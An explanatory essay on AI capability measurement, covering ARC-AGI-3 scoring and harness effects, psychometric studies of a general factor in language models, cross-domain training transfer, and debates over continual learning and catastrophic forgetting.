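
In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. A player might press each key and find that one block moves, then notice that touching a certain tile changes the block's shape, and guess that the aim is to match a shape elsewhere on the screen. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

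The designers took more care this time to keep the private games unfamiliar. They published only 25 games, made them easier than the other 110, and gave the private games mostly different mechanics. They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. One prizewinner in the 2026 ARC Prize competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores, which suggests that separating the public and private games had some effect.

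The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number taken by people who were also new to the game. For each level, the human number is divided by the player's number and the result is squared, so taking twice as many actions earns 25% and taking ten times as many earns 1%. In a game with five scored levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5. A player who completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the humans and then gets stuck scores 10%, because those levels carry 6/15 of the weight and each earns 25%.

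The final scoring rules heavily penalise trial and error. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that in the 2025 preview, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in one game, and the number of actions was used only to break ties. A program that methodically mapped the game's possible states could therefore compete. Under the final rules, if people need 50 actions for a level and such a program takes 5,000, the program scores 0.01% for that level.

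The squaring also makes the launch scores look worse than a simple count of completed levels would. Even so, a player who completed only the introductory level of every five-level game, at human efficiency, would score 6.7%, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a launch score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6, when models were compared with the second-best of ten human players. The foundation later switched to the upper-median player among those who completed the level.

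ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A machine scoring 60% might therefore be doing better than most of the testers.

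### What the harness lets a model remember

A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools, and early tests showed that it can make scores very misleading. Researchers built one by hand after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, though much of the strategy it had lacked came from the people who built the harness.

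OpenAI raised a different complaint in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, fewer than the roughly 50 actions a person takes to finish one of the later levels.

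When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's complaint was reasonable, since human testers remembered their plans between moves. But reports that Sol had beaten Opus 5 compared scores from different games. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private set, which is harder.

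The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his reply, ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as the company reports the settings and costs clearly.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the company built for its own model to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 at six levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Its best score with the adapter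 was 99.9%, at the "high" setting.

The best adapter run scored higher than the best Standard run and also cost less, averaging about $342 per game over the 55 semi-private games, compared with about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The press quickly repeated the 99.9% score beside Sol's 7.8%, which made the improvement look far larger than it was. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its first story made this comparison. The fair comparison, on the Standard harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise between two models from the same company within a few months.

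TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best Standard score. This doesn't show that the games need no reasoning, because a model at that setting can still write out its thinking in its visible replies. Astra's Standard scores weakly suggest that it did, since it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. One possible explanation is that visible notes were kept for the next move and hidden reasoning wasn't.

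Memory clearly mattered a great deal, but it can't explain everything. Even with its memory restored, Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on easier games. Astra did much better, so something besides memory had also been holding Sol back. In terms of the earlier toy calculation, scores on these games behaved more like a product of several abilities than a measure of reasoning alone. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's previous technical report, had already listed memory, exploration and planning among the abilities the new games would require.

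Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, later reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's general-purpose harness. If that result held on the private games, the harness would matter even more, because a model that officially scored 30% in July would already have had nearly all the ability it needed. But the figure comes from a vendor, and a company testing itself would normally have access only to the public games. ARC Prize itself has released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

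### Whether Astra's result means AGI

OpenAI promoted the 99.9% score at the launch, and its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". The score is a poor basis for that claim even under OpenAI's own long-standing definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but declines to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation had also warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so its position predates the result. Chollet reviewed the statement before publication. One weakness of this position is that the foundation replaces each test when machines master it and defines the gap to AGI as whatever remains. No result can count as reaching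 AGI unless someone says in advance which result would be enough.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they won. Astra wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves should come next. In a separate test where it could run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen. This is close to the program synthesis Chollet had in mind, except that a language model did it, and in an ordinary programming language rather than the special-purpose one he thought researchers would have to design.

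But counting actions measures only the experience gained inside the game, while Chollet's formula divides by experience and priors together. Astra's priors include whatever it learned from a vast body of text and any games in its training, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that was relevant. If OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games, it could learn each new one in very few moves and still score poorly on Chollet's 2019 measure. People have priors too, often including years of video games, but far fewer than a frontier model has.

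In the spring, the *ARC-AGI-3* report by Chollet and his colleagues argued that a model's reasoning depends on how well its training covers a subject and on whether the subject offers exact feedback, whereas human reasoning isn't bound by domain knowledge. This overstates the contrast, since an untrained person can't reason well about quantum physics either. But the report also described the best models as having limited ability in new domains, and five months later Astra mastered 55 games that its developers had supposedly never seen. Either Astra can learn unfamiliar things much better than its predecessors, or training had made this kind of game familiar. The private games rule out simple memorisation of answers, but they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

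When Chollet introduced ARC, he predicted that a machine with human-level results on it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He admitted that this might prove as wrong as Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive ability. So far ARC has been a better guide than chess. Scores on it began to rise at about the time reasoning models became useful for programming, whereas Deep Blue's victory led to little outside chess. But developers were also training these models heavily on code, so the two improvements could have a common cause.

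## Whether general reasoning is a single ability

Scores on other tests have risen along with those on ARC and programming. A language model that does well on one test usually does well on others, and psychologists noticed the same thing about people more than a century ago. This pattern is the main evidence for the first part of the bottleneck claim, that general reasoning is one ability.

### What a general factor is

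In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on quite different ones, and he proposed that a single general factor, g, lay behind them all. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would reproduce such correlations. A close relative, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between test-takers. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, this weighted sum captures the following share:

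(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair among ten tests has the same correlation, r, a single overall score per person accounts for 10% of the variance in results when the tests are unrelated, 55% when r is 0.5 and 82% when r is 0.8.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and that a general factor, g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. This factor is a robust summary of test performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that independently designed sets of tests yield g scores that correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts education and job performance.

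But a good summary doesn't have to correspond to a single mechanism. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlapping samples of many small abilities would produce the same pattern. Suppose people have 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 60. Two tests then share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6, even though no general ability exists. According to another theory, mutualism, separate abilities help one another develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. If mutualism is right, the first part of the bottleneck claim is false for people, but something like the third part is true, because improving one ability helps the others.

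### Language models as test-takers

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the same methods to language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, next-word prediction and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. Reasoning correlated with comprehension at 0.51, so the two were related but distinct. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. Even the reasoning factor was not very unified, since two deduction tasks were only weakly related to it. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models.

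Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variance among 77 models, and that the next emphasised mathematics and code. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor among 156 models.

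| Study | Models | Tests | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The 27 tasks in the 2023 study had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single component would have accounted for at least 58% of the variance in that study too. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to the choice of models and tests, and notes that psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people.

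The labels on the tests are also unreliable. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning. They expected reasoning to form a separate factor, but it didn't. One set of mathematics questions had the strongest link to the general factor, but three other mathematics tests correlated least with the rest, so the results give little support to the idea that reasoning and the general factor are the same thing. The tests covered a narrow range and included nothing spatial. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned.

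Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests, including games, video and office work on a computer. One component still accounted for about half the variance. A second, much smaller component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models good at computer tasks from those good at vision and hard mathematics. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

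### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also uses the idea of a general factor to rank models that have never taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27% on it and a model at 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the model at 150 should score 27%. Even if only that model has taken both benchmarks, its results are enough to place them on one scale, and the model at 130 should score about 5% on the harder one. Epoch estimates all these numbers together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

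This allows comparisons over longer periods, even though individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. But the method assumes a single scale, so a smoothly rising index isn't evidence that a single ability is rising. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models can get low scores, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The size of a gain also needs careful interpretation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, so a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

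### Models that differ mainly in scale

Suppose mathematics and translation depend on separate parts of a network, but both improve with more compute. If each correlates with compute at 0.85, they will correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is close to the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. Comparing small and large models could therefore produce a strong general factor even if the tasks share no underlying ability.

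Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. It warns that a wide range of release dates also inflates such correlations, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark.

Parameter count alone can't explain how strongly the tests correlate with each other. It correlated at 0.54 with the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found, and if every test correlated with size that strongly, size would produce a correlation of only about 0.29 between tests. But parameter count is a poor measure of scale, since it leaves out training data and better algorithms.

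Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in studies of language model scores is largely a proxy for model size. When he removed the effect of size from scores on 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When he added size to the statistical model and rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, a single factor with 72% of the shared variance was replaced by two with 41% and 36%. The rescaling seems to explain most of this change, because it produced nearly the same split without the size term.

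Krakauer removed the trend over time instead, which reduced the leading component's share from 90% to 77%. Much common variation therefore remains after either correction. Some of it could come from differences in money and staff, since a well-funded company can make a model that is better at everything than others of the same size and date.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. One component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four later ones. Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer accepts. He also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of trade-offs between specialised abilities. But the five tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's remainders must add up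 to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be close to −0.25 whatever the models' abilities.

The way the remainders grouped is more informative. School word problems grouped with a programming test, while competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science questions. This split between two kinds of mathematics fits poorly with the view that even mathematical reasoning is one skill.

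Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. By June 2026 an Anthropic model led FrontierMath's hardest tier, but this fits either world, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly or the improvement may have come from elsewhere.

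One way to separate the two would be to test models on something unusual that developers hadn't prepared for and check whether the scores still follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what was in the training data. The alternative is to train a model on one subject and measure how its scores on other subjects change. The model stays the same size, so scale can't explain the result.

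### Training on one subject and testing on others

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning (RL) and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

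| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost more than half its score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. RL raised the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. A survey of more than 20 existing models showed a similar difference between the two methods.

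The RL result is some evidence for a shared ability, since practice at mathematics improved programming. RL also changed the model less than imitation did. The words whose probabilities rose most under RL included "but" and "so", which are useful in almost any argument, while imitation shifted many words unrelated to the task. However, much of RL's average gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average gain was about ten points for RL and about one for imitation.

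Later work found a less sharp contrast between supervised training and RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on other subjects often falls early in supervised training and then recovers, so researchers who stop training early can mistake a temporary dip for a failure to generalise. Good training solutions and a capable starting model also helped the models generalise, though they became less safe as their reasoning improved. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that the source of the training solutions makes a large difference, but that RL still generalises better. Because transfer depends heavily on the training method and data, a failed transfer experiment doesn't prove that two skills are separate.

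Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment in *When Domains Interact*. They used RL to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The table shows gains in percentage points.

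| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve its performance on the puzzles. If RL had been building one general ability, each kind of training should have helped with the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and almost any practice at reasoning made that knowledge usable. Logic puzzles were rarer in pretraining, so the model had to learn them directly.

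Some of the transfer to science probably has an even simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to finish with an answer in the expected form. It began at about 10% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics, it still scored only 19.6%. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related result in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning, presumably by teaching it the format.

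*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds that transfer varies sharply with the training subject. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat requests, with another network scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. Chat probably teaches a model little mathematics, so this too seems to be a case of an existing ability becoming easier to use.

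Training a model on one subject can make it worse at another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. With mathematics first and science second, the science score reached 40.8%. A single reasoning ability should not get worse with practice, though a model could keep that ability and still lose some of its scientific knowledge or its habits in answering science questions.

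These experiments best fit a picture in which a model learns a few widely useful habits, such as working in steps and checking the result, but has to learn many other skills separately. This is less generality than the first part of the bottleneck claim requires, but more than in the contingent world, where skills are completely separate. The evidence comes from small models, most of them from the Qwen family, and skills might carry over between subjects more in larger models.

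### Olympiad medals and elementary mistakes

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how models can win Olympiad gold medals yet make elementary mistakes (Observer, 2026). He considers this unevenness one of several problems developers must solve before AGI.

A set of models can show a strong general factor even if each model's abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on mathematics and 5%, 10% and 15% on memory. The scores correlate perfectly, but all three models do very badly on memory. Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it can't detect a weakness that they all share. If every model scored zero on memory, the test would contribute no variance and drop out of the analysis.

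An elementary mistake can mean that a model lacks a particular skill, or that it has the skill but applies it unreliably. Repeating the questions helps to distinguish the two. Suppose two models each score 80% on an easy test of yes-or-no questions. One always gets the same 80% of the questions right and the rest wrong, while the other has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. If both take the test five times and are scored on their most common answer to each question, the first stays at 80% and the second rises to about 94%.

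Language models show some of both. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted scores. A model that solves a problem under one wording but not another seems to have some form of the necessary skill but use it unreliably, although it may instead have memorised the familiar version. The base models that could solve competition problems when given many tries are a clearer example of an unreliable ability.

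GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is different, because a model with fixed parameters won't learn anything lasting from experience, however many attempts it gets. Knights and knaves puzzles are an intermediate case. The small model solved only about a fifth of them at first and improved little through practice at other subjects, but direct training took it to nearly 98%, so the skill it lacked was easy to teach. Developers can fill such gaps one at a time, but they have to find each one first, and a single advance in general reasoning would not fill them all.

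## Whether the missing ability is learning from experience

GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories suggests that the bottleneck may be learning from experience rather than general reasoning. On this view, models already reason well enough for most jobs but lack continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from new experience after deployment without losing what they learned before.

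The argument starts from the facts that a released model's parameters are fixed and that people become good at a job mostly through months of practice and feedback. Few people dispute either fact. The disagreement is over supporters' further claim that written notes and long conversation histories can't replace this kind of learning.

### Patel's case

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known version of the argument in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at this work, which he found impressive, but unlike his human editors, they never improved. The editors got better because they noticed small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked.

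Patel had read the models' chains of thought and was convinced that they were really reasoning, so he didn't blame poor reasoning. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. No beginner could play well from the notes, however good they became.

Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding of his style when the session ended. Coding tools summarise long sessions to save space, and he found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement from earlier in the session because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does.

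This was one person's experience with the models of early 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that some simple extra training would probably fix the models' problems with Patel's podcasting tasks, and that something else limited the models on most useful work. Software agents, for example, still couldn't match a person given three hours. If Greenblatt was right, learning should matter more as developers fix those other weaknesses, much as it became the limit in the toy calculation once reasoning improved.

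In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel drew a different kind of evidence from AI companies' spending. They pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might need. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job.

Teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel partly accepts this argument, but it doesn't cover knowledge that only one workplace needs. A biologist told Patel that her work involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was an easy classification problem to train for. Patel argued that nobody would build a separate training programme for each lab's way of preparing slides, and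 then another for the lab's next small task.

### Sutskever and Hassabis

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is in learning itself. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resembled the first.

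One possible explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he infers that people have a better general method of learning. He could be wrong, because mathematics may reuse older abilities such as spatial sense. Sutskever declined to describe the method he has in mind, so outsiders can't judge it.

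Sutskever would also change the goal. He says a human being isn't an AGI by the usual definition, because a person doesn't know how to do most jobs. He wants to build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

Unlike Patel, Hassabis still counts some kinds of reasoning among the missing abilities. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he says that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. He is sure that large models will be a key component, but not sure that they will be the only one.

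### How much data learning takes

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. The network behind DeepSeek's R1 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 74,000 times as many. Patel estimates that the largest training sets contain hundreds of trillions of tokens.

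He considers whether evolution did the equivalent of this training, and concludes that it probably supplied the method of learning rather than the knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He also doesn't think sights and sounds make up the difference, because people born blind or deaf receive far less of this data and are just as intelligent.

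Larger networks learn more from each example, so a network the size of a brain might catch up. Patel tests this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to a language model's prediction error, or loss:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, so the developer could use about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten, and both figures are far smaller than a factor of 74,000. The formula describes one family of networks trained in one way, so a different method might do much better.

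A company can often afford inefficient learning because it trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Inefficiency becomes a problem when data is scarce. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel notes that reinforcement learning relies on repeating the same task many times. A thousand agents can each try to add a feature to identical copies of a program, and training can reinforce whatever worked. But nobody can rerun an election or start the same company a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. To learn such work from experience, a system must learn a lot from very few attempts.

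### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating a model's parameters after release is one way to let it learn from experience, but this can damage abilities it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a network with only two parameters, a and b, that multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Both parameters start at 0, and training the network to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1) raises each to 1.

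If the same network is then trained to answer 0 when the inputs are (1, 0), only a affects the answer, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 1. The network now gets the new task right, but it answers 1 instead of 2 on the old one. Setting a to 0 and b to 2 would solve both tasks, and the network would have reached those values if training had alternated between the two.

Developers therefore mix old examples with new ones, a method called replay. One theory holds that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing an experience quickly and the cortex then learning it gradually alongside other memories. Another common remedy, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original network and trains a small set of extra parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for a changed recipe but wouldn't turn the book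 into a motorcycle repair manual.

Sources disagree about how serious forgetting is for large models. Transformer cites some evidence that it gets worse with size. The researcher Andrew Lampinen argues the opposite in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), citing studies in which wider networks forget less and pretraining helps more as networks grow. Companies also train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure forgetting, since larger models often start with higher scores, which can fall further.

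A network's performance can also make its forgetting look worse than it is. Lampinen describes experiments in which a network failed at an old task but still held most of the relevant information internally, and retraining only its output layers recovered the skill fairly easily.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta, including Richard Sutton, showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained the same network on a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to distinguish a different pair of object types, using 600 pictures of each.

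The researchers chose the pairs at random, so later pairs were no harder on average. Yet accuracy on new pairs fell from as much as 89% early in the series to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear model achieves. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because they tested the network only on the pair it had just been trained on.

Part of the cause was that many of the network's units had stopped responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every picture, training can't change the unit's incoming connections, so it keeps outputting zero. Other units came to duplicate one another, and the connections grew so large that ordinary adjustments barely changed them.

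The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to normal training. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes, based on the size of the unit's output and of its outgoing connections. Occasionally it resets one of the least useful units by giving it new random incoming connections. In one experiment, the method reset about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. A reset unit starts with its outgoing connections set to zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's answers, and it can't be reset again until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well, but the method doesn't by itself stop them from forgetting old ones.

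Lampinen notes that standard techniques such as weight decay, which keeps connections small, also reduce loss of plasticity considerably. Some researchers attribute the loss partly to the abrupt switches between artificial tasks, since a gradually changing world might preserve plasticity better. Language models clearly keep learning through their few training stages, but that is weak evidence that a model could keep learning if it updated its parameters after every working day, which would mean hundreds of updates a year.

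### Notes, retrieval and longer context

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that existing systems already count as AGI and that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects larger systems to learn in a way "indistinguishable from how humans do it" without a special breakthrough. Developers would give models much more context, let them retrieve stored information, and often replace them with newly trained versions.

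At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, an employee working eight-hour days takes in about two million words in six months. Some models have already offered context windows of around two million tokens, which might hold much of what the employee heard and read. But a context that long needs a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes for each token in context. Two million tokens would need 640 gigabytes for a single user, more than four times the size of the model itself. Video would fill the context much faster, since Patel estimates that one hour takes up about a million tokens.

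Newer designs compress this memory. A system can also keep most of its notes outside the context and look them up, but it then has to judge which ones are relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post broadly on Lambert's side, describes a test in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple while another model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing it up. Its author expects better models to use their notes better, in which case this ability would improve along with reasoning.

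The strongest evidence for Lambert's side is that GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games with its parameters fixed, helped by a harness that kept its earlier reasoning. But the games are small, so this is only weak evidence that a model could build up six months of knowledge about an organisation and its customers.

Patel also doubts that learning within context will improve enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. If skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, Patel sees less reason to expect skill at office work to carry over to building a business.

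Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A model that imitates human writing is trained on what people wrote after they learned something, but usually not on the changes in their brains that produced the learning. One commenter replied that a model can leave itself notes, such as where to look first when a certain bug appears. Byrnes didn't consider this adequate. A programmer can write down most of what fixed a bug, so his objection seems strongest for skills that people can't put into words, such as shaping a note on a saxophone.

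### Moving experience into the weights

Several methods would let a model keep what it learned in a session. On-policy self-distillation uses two versions of the same model, one with the session in its context and one without. Suppose a model learns during a week-long session that a company writes dates with the day first. The version with the session gives a 95% probability to reading 03/04 as 3 April, while the version without it gives 30%. The version without the session then attempts similar tasks, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the other version.

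Patel says that, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the method doesn't require anyone to check the final answer, and it gives the model a training signal at every word instead of one reward at the end. The model also doesn't have to memorise the whole session. But the method can preserve only what the model learned in context, and that would include any errors. Transformer warns that if every user's feedback changed a model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Updates after release could also invalidate earlier safety tests.

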